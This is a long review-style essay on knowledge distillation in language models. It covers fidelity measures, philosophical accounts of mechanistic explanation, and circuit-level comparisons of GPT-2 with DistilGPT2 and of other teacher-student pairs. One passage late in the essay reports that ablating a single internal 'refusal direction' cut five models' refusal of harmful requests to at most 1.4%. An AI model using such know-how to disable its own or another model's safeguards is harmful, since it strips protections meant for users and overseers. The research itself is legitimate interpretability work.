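On-policy training can bring a student closer to its teacher. In *Do As I Do, Not As I Say*, training on 300 questions about charts cut the average divergence per token from 0.47 to 0.23 on 100 test questions. If these figures are in nats, then before training the student typically gave its own tokens about 1.6 times the probability the teacher gave them, and afterwards about 1.26 times. On one question that the researchers compared before and after training, a large disagreement over how to begin the answer almost disappeared, and the remaining disagreement was spread thinly over the text.

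The comparison is between a distilled student and the same model before distillation. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the on-policy part, since training on the teacher's text might also have reduced the divergence. There was no control student with a different teacher. The improvement is also in the quantity that on-policy training tries to lower, which is usually the reverse KL divergence:

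$$\mathrm{KL}(q\|p) = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

Let $p$ be the teacher's distribution and $q$ the student's. Their order in the divergence matters a great deal when the student gives little probability to some of the teacher's likely continuations. Suppose the teacher splits its probability evenly between two continuations, and the student gives 0.99 to one and 0.01 to the other. The reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$, is 0.64, and the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, is 1.61. If the student gave the second continuation no probability, the reverse divergence would rise only to 0.69, while the forward divergence would be infinite. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains that the reverse form penalises a student for generating text that is unlikely under the teacher, but takes no account of likely continuations that the student never generates.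 A student can therefore match its teacher more closely on text the student generates and still lack much of the teacher's variety.

The amount of data involved also limits how closely a student can match its teacher. A modern vocabulary can have 250,000 tokens, so sending the teacher's probability for every token at every position means moving a lot of data. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) lists two ways to send less: comparing the models on a short list of likely tokens, or only on the token the student chose. Yang and colleagues show that the short list biases the training because it ignores the rest of the vocabulary, while the single token gives the right result on average but is very noisy. Their method combines the two. A student trained with it scored an average of 4.4 points higher in mathematics than one trained with a close rival method. Like most work on the subject,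 the paper reports accuracy rather than agreement with the teacher.

On-policy training can also pass on a teacher's attitudes, even when the teacher writes none of the text the student learns from. Tang and Yen repeated their experiment with students that wrote their own answers to 6,943 ordinary questions, while a teacher only scored the tokens they chose. The gap between students of the harm-accepting and harm-avoiding teachers was 7.4 points for Qwen and 9.1 for Granite. These gaps were much smaller than when students trained on the teachers' written answers, but the questions and the loss were also different, so the comparison doesn't show which method transfers more.

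### Which signals carry which properties

No single figure can express how faithful a language-model student is, because different training signals preserve different properties. Correct final answers transfer most easily, since every signal contains them. For the other properties, the evidence so far is as follows:

| Property of the teacher | Signal that carried it | Main limit of the evidence |
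|---|---|---|
| Broad attitudes | Correct written answers, or scores on the student's own text | Strong with Qwen teachers, weak with Mistral teachers |
| Rare responses to a particular cue | Probabilities, but hardly ever sampled text | One study, small models |
| Spread of possible answers | Several sampled answers, better than one | No better than a student without the teacher's answers |
| Habits in using tools | Records of the teacher's actions | One pair of models, no control student |
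| Next-token probabilities | The teacher's probabilities on the student's own text | No comparison with other distillation methods |

Wang argues that developers should measure such properties one by one. The proposed measure has the same form as the earlier definition of compression, but it compares an observable sign of the property, such as stated confidence or choice of tool, on inputs where the property matters. Those inputs may be rare in ordinary tests.

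Wang proposes that each distilled model come with a "Distillation Loss Statement" stating what the developers tried to preserve, what the student lost and why they consider the loss acceptable. The proposal rests on other people's experiments, and its survey of 50 papers is illustrative rather than systematic. The statement would also be hard to write when developers can use the teacher only through a company's online service that returns no probabilities. They could still run both models on the same prompts and publish how often their answers, refusals and actions differ.

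## Why the same outputs do not show the same computation

The students described so far match their teachers only in part. A student that gave the teacher's exact probabilities on every possible input would have perfect fidelity, but people who studied it still might not learn how the teacher works.

### What an explanation of a mechanism must supply

In the philosophy of science, a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised so that they produce some phenomenon. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) applies this idea to neural networks, and adds that knowing a mechanism helps people work out how to change or control what it produces. An explanation of how a network computes must therefore identify the internal steps between input and output, and correctly predict what happens when someone changes them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic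 Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) similarly require an explanation to give a causal account of the model itself, and require that evidence could prove this account wrong.

Outputs alone do not show how a program computed them. For example, one program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n in a loop, and another uses the formula n(n+1)/2. For n = 100, both return 5050. The loop keeps a running total, which is 1275 after step 50. If someone pauses the loop there, adds 1 to the total and resumes it, the loop returns 5051. The formula has no running total, so nobody can make the same change to it.

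Anyone with the formula can work out the loop's answer for any n, and faster than the loop can. But they could not predict the 5051 from the formula, or that the loop takes about twice as long when n doubles.

Reading a program's internal values isn't enough either. Suppose the formula program also stored the number 1275 in a variable that it never used again. An inspector would find the loop's halfway total in memory, but changing that value would not affect the answer. Researchers train small classifiers, called probes, to detect information in a network's internal activity. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same weakness in probes, which can find information that the network holds but doesn't use.

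Researchers therefore test explanations by intervention. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represents Texas and then gets from Texas to Austin. When they replaced the representation of Texas with one of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had memorised "Dallas, so Austin" would probably still have answered "Austin".

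In symbols, an explanation consists of an algorithm $A$ and a mapping that pairs each of its variables $v$ with some internal activity $h$ of the network $f$. It is correct for a given change if

$$A(x;\; v \leftarrow c) = f(x;\; h \leftarrow c')$$

The right-hand side is the network's output for input $x$ after someone sets $h$ to $c'$. The left-hand side is the algorithm's output after the corresponding change to $v$. In an interchange intervention, $c'$ is the value that $h$ takes when the network processes a different input. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these interventions for which the two outputs match.

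### Marr, Pylyshyn and Craver

Cognitive scientists met this problem long before anyone distilled a network, because they usually had to infer what happens in a mind from what a person does. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr separated three levels at which one can describe an information-processing system:

| Level | Loop | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Computation: what the system computes, and why | The sum from 1 to n | The sum from 1 to n |
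| Algorithm: the steps and representations it uses | A running total and n additions | One addition, one multiplication, one halving |
| Implementation: the physical parts that carry out the steps | A computer chip | Perhaps the same chip |

The standard distillation loss compares teacher and student only at the level of computation.

Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Computation and Cognition* (1984), called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also compute those outputs with the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. A perfect student would be weakly equivalent to its teacher by definition. Pylyshyn suggested looking for evidence of strong equivalence by comparing how the time each system takes varies with the input. Timing would distinguish the loop from the formula, but it helps little with an ordinary image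 classifier, which does the same amount of arithmetic for every picture.

In *When mechanistic models explain* (2006), the philosopher of neuroscience Carl Craver distinguishes models that describe a phenomenon from models of the mechanism behind it. One of his examples is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's 1952 equations for the electrical signal in a nerve cell. The equations fitted the signal very well, but Hodgkin and Huxley warned that this fit was not evidence for the mechanism they had in mind when they wrote the equations. Craver also distinguishes accounts of how a system could work from accounts of how it actually works. A student model is one possible way to get its teacher's outputs, just as the formula is one possible way to get the loop's answers.

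### The argument

The case against treating a student as an explanation of its teacher rests on three premises:

1. The student gets nothing from the teacher except its outputs on a sample of inputs.
2. Different computations can produce those outputs.
3. To explain how the teacher produces them, one must know which of these computations it carries out.

If all three are true, the student alone does not explain how the teacher works. Two teachers could give identical outputs on the distillation inputs, one by a method like the loop's and the other by a method like the formula's. If engineers train a student from each, using the same starting weights and order of data, every loss and weight adjustment will match across the two runs, and the students will end up identical. No study of a student could then reveal which teacher it came from.

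Probability theory gives the same result. Let $M_1$ and $M_2$ be the two possible mechanisms and $S$ the finished student:

$$\frac{P(M_1 \mid S)}{P(M_2 \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid M_1)}{P(S \mid M_2)}\cdot\frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)} = \frac{P(M_1)}{P(M_2)}$$

The first ratio on the right is 1 because both teachers produce the same student. Seeing the student therefore does not change the odds. If one mechanism was already much more likely, it still is, and most of the serious objections to the argument are about those prior odds.

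### What passes from teacher to student

The first premise is true of the standard method, but not of everything engineers call distillation. The Minitron students began with part of their teacher's weights, and some other methods train the student to match the teacher's internal activity. In those cases the student gets direct information about the teacher's mechanism.

Outputs can also contain a lot of information about the inside of a network. Phuong and Lampert's linear student recovered its teacher's weights exactly from enough soft targets. In subliminal learning, a student that shares the teacher's base model can pick up a trait from strings of numbers the teacher generated. The student gets only outputs in both cases, but when the form of the network or its starting weights are already known, those outputs may leave few mechanisms to choose between.

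### Different computations with the same outputs

The philosopher Ned Block gave an extreme case in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of up to an hour. Whenever someone types a sentence, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins exactly like the current one and prints the next line. It could pass for an intelligent person, but it only searches a list that its programmers wrote. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

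*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) adds the condition that, to count as equivalent to the system it copies, such a table must respond as that system does both to ordinary inputs and to interventions on its inner states. A table that did so would no longer be a mere table, because it would have the organisation of the original.

Block's machine shows that identical behaviour can come from very different processing, but no real network could work like that on a wide range of inputs because the table would be too large. The number of possible colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels has about 7,400 digits. For a fixed test set, however, a table is easy to make. With a list of 10,000 answers from Alice, Bob could match the teacher on every test image without processing any images.

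In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round as hours do on a clock, so that 10 + 3 = 1 on a 12-hour dial. Many of the networks placed the numbers round a circle, but they did not all use the circle in the same way.

- In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the two angles. On a 12-hour dial, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Together they make 390°, which is the same as 30°, the position of 1.
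- In the "Pizza" algorithm, the network finds the point halfway between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The halfway points of all the pairs that add up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 5 and 8, lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find out which line the point is on.

The Pizza algorithm fails for numbers on opposite sides of the dial because the point halfway between them is always the centre. For example, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different. The networks overcame this by using several circles, with the numbers in a different order on each. In experiments on addition modulo 59, when the researchers kept only one circle in a Pizza network, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the complete network got 100%.

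The choice of algorithm depended on the architecture. The Clock algorithm needs multiplication, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that weighs information from different positions in the input. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which simpler layers can compute. As Zhong and colleagues weakened attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from Clock to Pizza. So a student without attention, trained only on the right answers from a Clock network, would probably not use the Clock algorithm. Only about a third of their one-layer networks used circles, and how the others add is less well understood.

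These networks have the same top answers but not the same full outputs. For a single circle, the logits for a candidate answer $c$ are

$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

$$Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the numbers to add and $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers. On the 12-hour dial, the Clock logit for the right answer is always 1. The Pizza logit is 0.71 for 5 + 8 and only 0.26 for 10 + 3. A student that matched all the logits of a Pizza teacher would have to reproduce this pattern, which would be good evidence against a pure Clock. Modular addition therefore supports the second premise when fidelity means top-1 agreement, and is much weaker support when it means matching the full distribution.

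In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) construct two systems whose full output distributions match. One is a network of four units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain in which each unit copies the one before it. Both are noisy, so their outputs are probabilities, and these are exactly the same two time steps after the input. The researchers prove that, for any single delay, every network with feedback has a counterpart without feedback that matches it in this way.

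### When two descriptions are one mechanism

Whether two computations count as different depends on how much detail one includes. Suppose one loop adds the numbers from 1 up to 100 and another adds them from 100 down to 1. After step 50, the first loop's running total is 1275 and the second's is 3775. Adding 1 to either total at that point would change the final result from 5050 to 5051. Both loops add the numbers one at a time, so for many purposes they are the same algorithm.

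*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm and differ in the details. In both, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and the groups together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after dividing a number by 3 and by 5 determine its remainder after dividing by 15.

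The abstract description is fair, but the details still affect what happens when someone intervenes. After Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle, the Pizza network failed on numbers that were nearly opposite each other on the remaining circle, while the Clock network's accuracy did not depend on the distance between the numbers. An engineer who relied only on the abstract description would not have predicted this difference.

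Counts of components also need careful interpretation, because networks can do the same task with different numbers of them. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 small networks learned to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all 30 were right every time. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of units that carried this information, meaning that copying those units' activity from another run changed the answer accordingly more than 90% of the time. The set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Language models from one family all recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the smallest set of attention heads (units that move information between positions) had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in both a smaller and a larger model.

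These results show that equally accurate networks can have circuits of different sizes. They are weaker evidence that the networks use different algorithms, because circuit size depends on the 90% threshold. In one network, the circuit shrank from four units to three between two saved stages of training only because the best set of three had crossed the threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different structures but were interchangeable in function, and its title suggests counting such circuits as one mechanism.

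*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) shows a clearer difference between small networks that draw a picture of a skull by computing each pixel's colour from its position. One network represents the skull's symmetry internally, while networks trained in the ordinary way usually have two separate but entangled pathways, one for each side. Changing the weights reveals this difference, which isn't visible in the finished pictures.

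### Whether experiments can identify a mechanism

A mechanism is identifiable from a type of experiment if no other mechanism would give the same results. He and colleagues make this exact with a quantity $D^*$, the average amount of evidence, in nats, that each trial provides against the nearest mechanism for which the claim is false. Anyone who wants at most a probability $\alpha$ of asserting a false claim, and is sure to assert a true one eventually, needs on average at least

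$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. For the matched pair above, $D^*$ is zero as long as the experimenter sees only inputs and outputs at the chosen delay, so no number of trials is enough. Recording a single inner unit provides about 0.18 nats per trial, which gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. One look inside is worth more than any amount of that behavioural data.

Full access does not always give a unique explanation, though. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network had two hidden layers of three units each, so they could check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They could interpret each circuit as a combination of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average.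 For example, XOR can be expressed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A".

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the layers from two units to five. The number fell when they trained a network on several logical operations at once, probably because the network then had less spare capacity.

These figures concern different explanations of a single network rather than different networks that behave the same way. Some of the explanations may also be compatible. If a network has two pathways that can each do the job alone, a circuit containing either one passes the removal test, and a full account would mention both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions to deal with it.

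Interventions can also mislead. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm for the same task if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. They reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a language task even with randomly initialised models. A powerful enough mapping can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network. Correct predictions are therefore evidence only if the mapping is simple, and there is no agreed rule for how simple it must be.

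The argument against the student holds even if the teacher has no single mechanism for the student to miss, provided that the third premise requires only correct predictions of what interventions do to the teacher. The results of interventions are facts about the teacher, whatever algorithm people read into it. For example, adding 1 to the loop's total after step 50 gives 5051 under every acceptable description of the loop.

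The ambiguity may also be smaller in practice. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

### When few candidates remain

The most promising reply to the argument is that the second premise, though true in principle, may matter little for real student networks. A small network cannot store a huge lookup table. If the teacher and student also share an architecture and training data, perhaps only one efficient method is available to both.

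Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out when linear networks with two layers of weights can produce the same outputs through different computations. A network with one hidden unit that multiplies its input by 6 could have weights of 2 and 3, 1 and 6, or 0.001 and 6,000. The output is the same in each case, but the hidden unit's activity can be almost any size. With many hidden units, the activity can vary in many more ways. In one example, the researchers arranged the hidden activity for a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing any output.

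If the sum of the squared weights must also be as small as possible, the weights must both be √6, about 2.45, or both be −2.45. In larger networks, the same requirement fixes how similar the hidden activity is for any two inputs, and leaves only rotations and reflections free. By Braun and colleagues' formula, this pattern of similarity doesn't depend on the number of hidden units, provided there are enough, so a narrower student would share it with its teacher. Engineers often penalise large weights during training, which pushes networks towards meeting this requirement. Braun and colleagues also found that networks that tolerate noise in their weights have much less freedom, but that tolerating noisy inputs or generalising well doesn't restrict networks in this way.

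This supports the reply, although the proofs cover only linear networks with a single hidden layer. The simulations suggest that similar principles hold in non-linear networks. But favouring small size or small weights doesn't always narrow the candidates to one. The loop and the formula are both very short programs, and the Clock and Pizza networks learned the same task with nearly the same architecture.

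In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count the numbers to detect duplicates. From these they built 600 transformers, 100 for each algorithm, all at least 96% accurate. This shows that transformers can solve the task in different ways, but not that training would find all of them, because Sun and Toneva wrote the algorithms by hand.

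Their method compares the internal activity of two models after changing parts that don't affect the answer. It usually distinguished the six algorithms. They then applied it to a task in which a language model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". By this measure, Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters used the same algorithm, as earlier studies of their circuits had also concluded. For this task, someone could learn how the large model works by studying the small one.

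Neither Pythia model was trained to imitate the other, but the result shows that a much smaller network can sometimes stand in for a large one. Sun and Toneva could conclude this because they compared the internals of both models. Equal performance would not have been enough evidence, since GPT-2 models can do the same task but, by this measure, mostly do it differently.

### When the function is the explanation wanted

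The third premise depends on people wanting to know how the teacher computes its answers, but often they want to know something else. If someone asks why the loop returned 5050, "because that is the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100" is a good answer, and the formula can help show that it is right. Marr thought it very hard to understand an algorithm without first knowing what it computes and why.

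Lillicrap and Kording give a further reason not to insist that an explanation describe the mechanism. They point out that researchers can already list every weight and operation in a trained network and still don't feel that they grasp how it works. They suggest that the learning rule, the architecture and the training objective are far easier to understand, and more useful to someone who wants to build a different network. A student doesn't supply that kind of explanation, of how the teacher came about, either, but "how does it work?" can have several good answers.

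*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a way to state what is at issue. It treats an explanation as a simpler model that should answer a chosen set of questions about the original. The error of an explanation $e$ of a teacher $f$ can then take the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(e),\,q(f)\big)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the chosen range of questions $q$, and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. This has the same form as the earlier definition of compression, with questions in place of inputs. If every question is of the type "what is the output for this input?", a perfect student has zero error. If the range includes "what would the output be if this internal value were different?", the student may give wrong answers, or have no such value to change.

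Méloux and colleagues discuss a similar pragmatic view, on which it doesn't matter if several explanations fit, as long as they help people predict and control the system. For example, a doctor may only want to know which features of a scan affect a network's diagnosis. A student that matched the network's output on every input, and that she could understand, would meet her needs.

An engineer who wants to know whether an attacker could switch off a model's refusals needs to examine how the model produces them. In a study by He and colleagues, five language models refused between 65% and 91% of a set of harmful requests. In each model, the refusals depended on a single direction, which is a particular pattern of internal activity. With that direction removed, the models refused at most 1.4% of the requests. A student that refused exactly the same requests as its teacher might depend on one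 such direction or on several, so the engineer would have to intervene on the teacher itself to find out how many the teacher depends on.

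## What has been found inside distilled students

A few research groups have compared the internals of a student and its teacher to see which parts of each model produce its behaviour. The most detailed comparison is by Haskins and Adams, who studied GPT-2 and DistilGPT2. They also made less detailed comparisons of BERT with DistilBERT, and of Llama 3.1 8B with the Minitron depth student.

### Finding a circuit by ablation

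The main task was to continue a number sequence scattered through filler text, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." Each model's score was its margin, the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. The margin averaged 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT2. A margin of $m$ makes the correct number $e^m$ times as probable as the last prompt number, so these averages correspond to factors of about 450 and 43.

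Each layer of these models contains several attention heads and one MLP, a block that processes each position in the text separately. Haskins and Adams searched for the circuit as follows:

1. They ran the model on corrupted prompts and recorded each component's average output.
2. They put this average in place of the component's normal output, which removes what the component contributes about the sequence, and measured the margin again.
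3. They kept a component if its ablation cut the margin by at least 20%, working through the layers backwards and then forwards.
4. They tested the connections between components in the same way, a step called path patching.

Ablating everything outside the circuit left both models with about 80% of their margin, while ablating only the circuit pushed both margins slightly below zero.

Activation patching complements ablation, which shows what a model needs for a task, by testing how much a single component can restore. The researchers run the model on a prompt with its numbers scrambled, paste in one component's activity from a normal run, and measure how much of the correct number's advantage returns. By this test, the attention heads that detect the numbers sit in a single layer of each model. Restoring that layer's activity multiplied the correct number's advantage by 1.51 in the teacher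 and 1.63 in the student.

### The same three heads, and some missing parts

Three heads do the same jobs in both models. The first links each number to the ones before it, the second carries the numbers to the end of the prompt, and the third raises the logit of the next number. The table shows how much of the margin each model loses without each head. The figures in logits are the percentages multiplied by the model's normal margin.

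| Head's job | Teacher's loss (%) | Student's loss (%) | Teacher's loss (logits) | Student's loss (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | 33 | 88 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Moving them to the end | 42 | 73 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Producing the next number | 35 | 78 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Detecting repeated items | 28 | no such head found | 1.7 | |

The last row refers to head 5 in layer 1 of GPT-2, counting from 0. Despite its name, this head seems mainly to record the previous number. The student also has no close match for the MLP in the teacher's layer 8. That MLP pushes the output towards repeating the last number, which slightly lowers the margin.

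Haskins and Adams also report that the student merged two of the teacher's MLPs into one. Activity in the student's layer-4 MLP resembles that in the teacher's layer-9 and layer-10 MLPs, with similarities of 0.63 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the correct number emerges at those points in both models. But components with similar activity can differ in importance. In the BERT pair, the last MLPs of the two models had a similarity of 0.93, yet ablating this MLP reduced the margin by 77% in the teacher and only 5% in the student.

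The student's heavier reliance on single heads is the most consistent finding, though the percentages make it look larger than it is. DistilGPT2 has a smaller margin than its teacher, so an equal loss in logits is a larger share of it. Ablating the head that moves the numbers causes nearly the same loss in logits in both models. A smaller margin can't explain the result for the Llama pair, where the student's margin was slightly larger than the teacher's. Eight of that student's components each reduced the margin by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two of the teacher's.

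A student with half the layers has fewer heads to share the computation or serve as backups. Haskins and Adams attribute the fragility to the lower parameter count. They did not test a six-layer model trained on ordinary text, which might depend on single heads just as much, so the result may have little to do with distillation.

### A score for internal alignment

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams devised a score that a program can compute. It pairs each of the teacher's components with the student component of the same type whose activity is most similar. It then multiplies that similarity by a factor that is 1 when the two components matter equally to their models and smaller when they don't, and averages the results:

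$$A = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t,s)\in M} S(t,s)\,\big(1-|I_T(t)-I_S(s)|\big)$$

Here $M$ is the set of pairs and $S$ is the similarity. A component's influence $I$ is the margin lost when it is ablated, divided by the largest such loss in the same model.

A pair of components with similarity 0.9 and influences of 0.8 and 0.3 contributes 0.45. A pair with similarity 0.95 and influences of 0.02 and 0.01 contributes 0.94, although neither component does much for the task. The score weights every pair equally, and most components matter little to any one task. In the Llama teacher, fewer than 1% of components each account for more than a tenth of the margin. The score therefore depends mostly on components that the task hardly uses.

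| Models and task | Alignment | Teacher's margin | Student's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron, digits | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, digits | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, number words | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, names | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
| BERT and DistilBERT, digits | 0.887 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| BERT and DistilBERT, number words | 0.841 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
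| GPT-2 and DistilBERT, digits | 0.765 | 6.12 | −0.17 |

The number-word task replaces "4, 5, 6" with "four, five, six". In the name task about John, Mary and the store, the model has to name the person who receives the drink.

Haskins and Adams argue from these results that similar performance is a poor guide to similar computation. On both sequence tasks, the BERT models have closer margins than the GPT-2 models but lower alignment. But the BERT margins are close partly because neither BERT model does the tasks well, and on number words both score the wrong answer higher than the right one.

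DistilGPT2 gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one on number words and names, but its alignment score with GPT-2 is still 0.94 for number words and 0.92 for names. A high alignment score therefore doesn't mean that the student has a working copy of the teacher's circuit.

The last row is a useful check because DistilBERT learned from BERT, not GPT-2, and its architecture differs from GPT-2's, but the pair still scores 0.77. Since the influence factor can't exceed 1, their paired components must have an average similarity of at least 0.77. Choosing the best match for each component makes some resemblance likely even between unrelated networks. If unrelated networks score 0.77, the GPT-2 pair's 0.945 on digits is about three-quarters of the way from that baseline to a perfect score. A better baseline would be a model with DistilGPT2's architecture trained without the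 teacher, which would probably score higher than 0.77.

The score also depends on how researchers compute it. For the GPT-2 pair on digits, it was 0.945 with 384 examples but 0.865 with 100, a difference much larger than the width of the published confidence interval (0.9445 to 0.9457). Other ways of pairing components and scaling their influence gave values from 0.81 to 0.95. The order of the three teacher-student pairs stayed the same in every version, so the ranking is more reliable than the scores.

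### One ability lost and another kept

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, compared GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 on the name task and a task about years. Given a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", the model should assign its probability to endings above 32.

| | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Names: correct answers | 94.8% | 35.2% |
| Names: margin | 2.94 | −0.47 |
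| Years: correct answers | 94.0% | 87.3% |
| Years: probability on valid endings | 0.855 | 0.750 |

The student scored 35.2%, which is worse than guessing between two names, so it systematically prefers the wrong one. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that it may favour whichever name occurs twice, but they did not test this. Its perplexity on simple stories rose from 11.5 to 17.6, which shows a general decline but does not show that the student lost one ability and mostly kept the other.

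On prompts about years, Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a close match between head 1 in layer 9 of the teacher, GPT-2, and head 1 in layer 4 of the student, DistilGPT2. The two heads' attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945 across prompts. Two early heads that encode the starting year also had similar effects in both models. Patching either one restored 56% to 61% of the lost probability in GPT-2 and 47% to 52% in DistilGPT2. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't trace the whole chain from these heads to the output.

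On the name task, Faumi and Sumanathilaka searched the student for heads that do the final step, copying the right name to the end, and found none. They also patched seven of the student's heads, with almost no effect. That patching test is weak because they chose heads by their layer and head numbers in the teacher, although their own measurements show that layers correspond by relative depth. The student's last layer scored 0.79 against the teacher's last layer and 0.31 against the teacher's layer 5, on a 0-to-1 scale of how similarly two layers represent a set of texts. According to Haskins and Adams, one of the teacher's heads for this task, head 11 in layer 4, has a nearly identical counterpart in the student's layer 2, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka patched head 11 in the student's layer 4. The student's failure on the task is not in doubt, since both studies found it.

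They propose that a circuit survives if its essential steps fit within the student's depth. This is plausible for the name task, where GPT-2 uses a long chain of heads, but they tested only two circuits and one pair of models. DistilGPT2 can do the number task with digits but not with number words, even though both versions have the same structure, which suggests that depth isn't the only cause.

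### Weights the students inherited

None of these students learned only from its teacher's outputs. Minitron consists of half of Llama's layers, trained further. DistilBERT's developers took its starting weights from some of BERT's layers. Hugging Face's model description, *DistilGPT2*, reports a training procedure similar to DistilBERT's. Faumi and Sumanathilaka state that DistilGPT2 started from every other layer of GPT-2.

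The head numbers support this. In a network trained from random weights, any head in a layer could end up with a given job. But the three heads that both models use for number sequences have the same numbers in the student as in the teacher:

| Head's job | GPT-2 | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | Layer 2, head 4 |
| Moving them to the end | Layer 7, head 11 | Layer 3, head 11 |
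| Producing the next number | Layer 9, head 1 | Layer 4, head 1 |

With 12 heads per layer, three such matches would happen by chance about once in 1,728 cases. The matches probably arose because the student's layers 2, 3 and 4 began as copies of the teacher's layers 4, 7 and 9.

If so, several of the findings can be explained without distillation. No layer of the student could have come from GPT-2's layer 8, so the MLP missing from the student was probably never there. Layer 1, which contains the missing head, was probably skipped too. The student's layer-4 MLP would resemble the one in the teacher's layer 9 because it started as a copy. Faumi and Sumanathilaka describe the head for comparing years as "active remapping" of a late mechanism into a shallower network. But the same pair of heads produces the next number in a sequence, so the student probably had this head from the start.

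Inheritance doesn't fully explain the student's behaviour, because GPT-2's layer 9 also contains heads that copy names, yet the student can't do the name task. Training also changed the head that produces the next number. The correct number is among this head's top five tokens in 87% of prompts in the teacher and 97% in the student. The last number in the prompt is among them in 59% of prompts in the teacher but only 4% in the student, so the student's head is more specialised.

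Other details fit less well. In the BERT pair, the number-detecting head is head 2 in the teacher and head 9 in the student. Haskins and Adams couldn't find one head, head 5 in layer 1, in DistilGPT2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka found two heads that encode the starting year working in both models, and one of them has that same position. The two studies used different tasks and tests, and nobody has reconciled their results.

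### Features in distilled reasoning models

Circuits are hard to trace in larger models, so some researchers compare features instead. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that tends to occur in a recognisable context, such as after the word "wait". A sparse crosscoder learns one list of features for two or more models. It describes the models' activity on each token with a few features from the list, and each feature has a separate version for each model. If one model's version is much stronger than the other's, the feature belongs mainly to that model.

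Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, applied this to three students of DeepSeek-R1, a large model that writes out long chains of reasoning. The students were Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Baek and Tegmark compared each student with the same model before distillation.

Most of the 32,768 features were shared, but some belonged mainly to the distilled model, including features for doubting an earlier step and for checking an answer. Adding one feature to a student's activity made it reason at great length about "What is 5-1?", and adding another made it reach conclusions faster.

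The comparison doesn't show that they came from the teacher, because it didn't include DeepSeek-R1. A student could develop its own mechanism for determining when to write "wait". Baek and Tegmark also found that ablating reasoning features made words such as "wait" and "therefore" less likely in the distilled model but hardly changed their likelihood in the original. But they had chosen features that were stronger in the distilled model, so some difference was to be expected.

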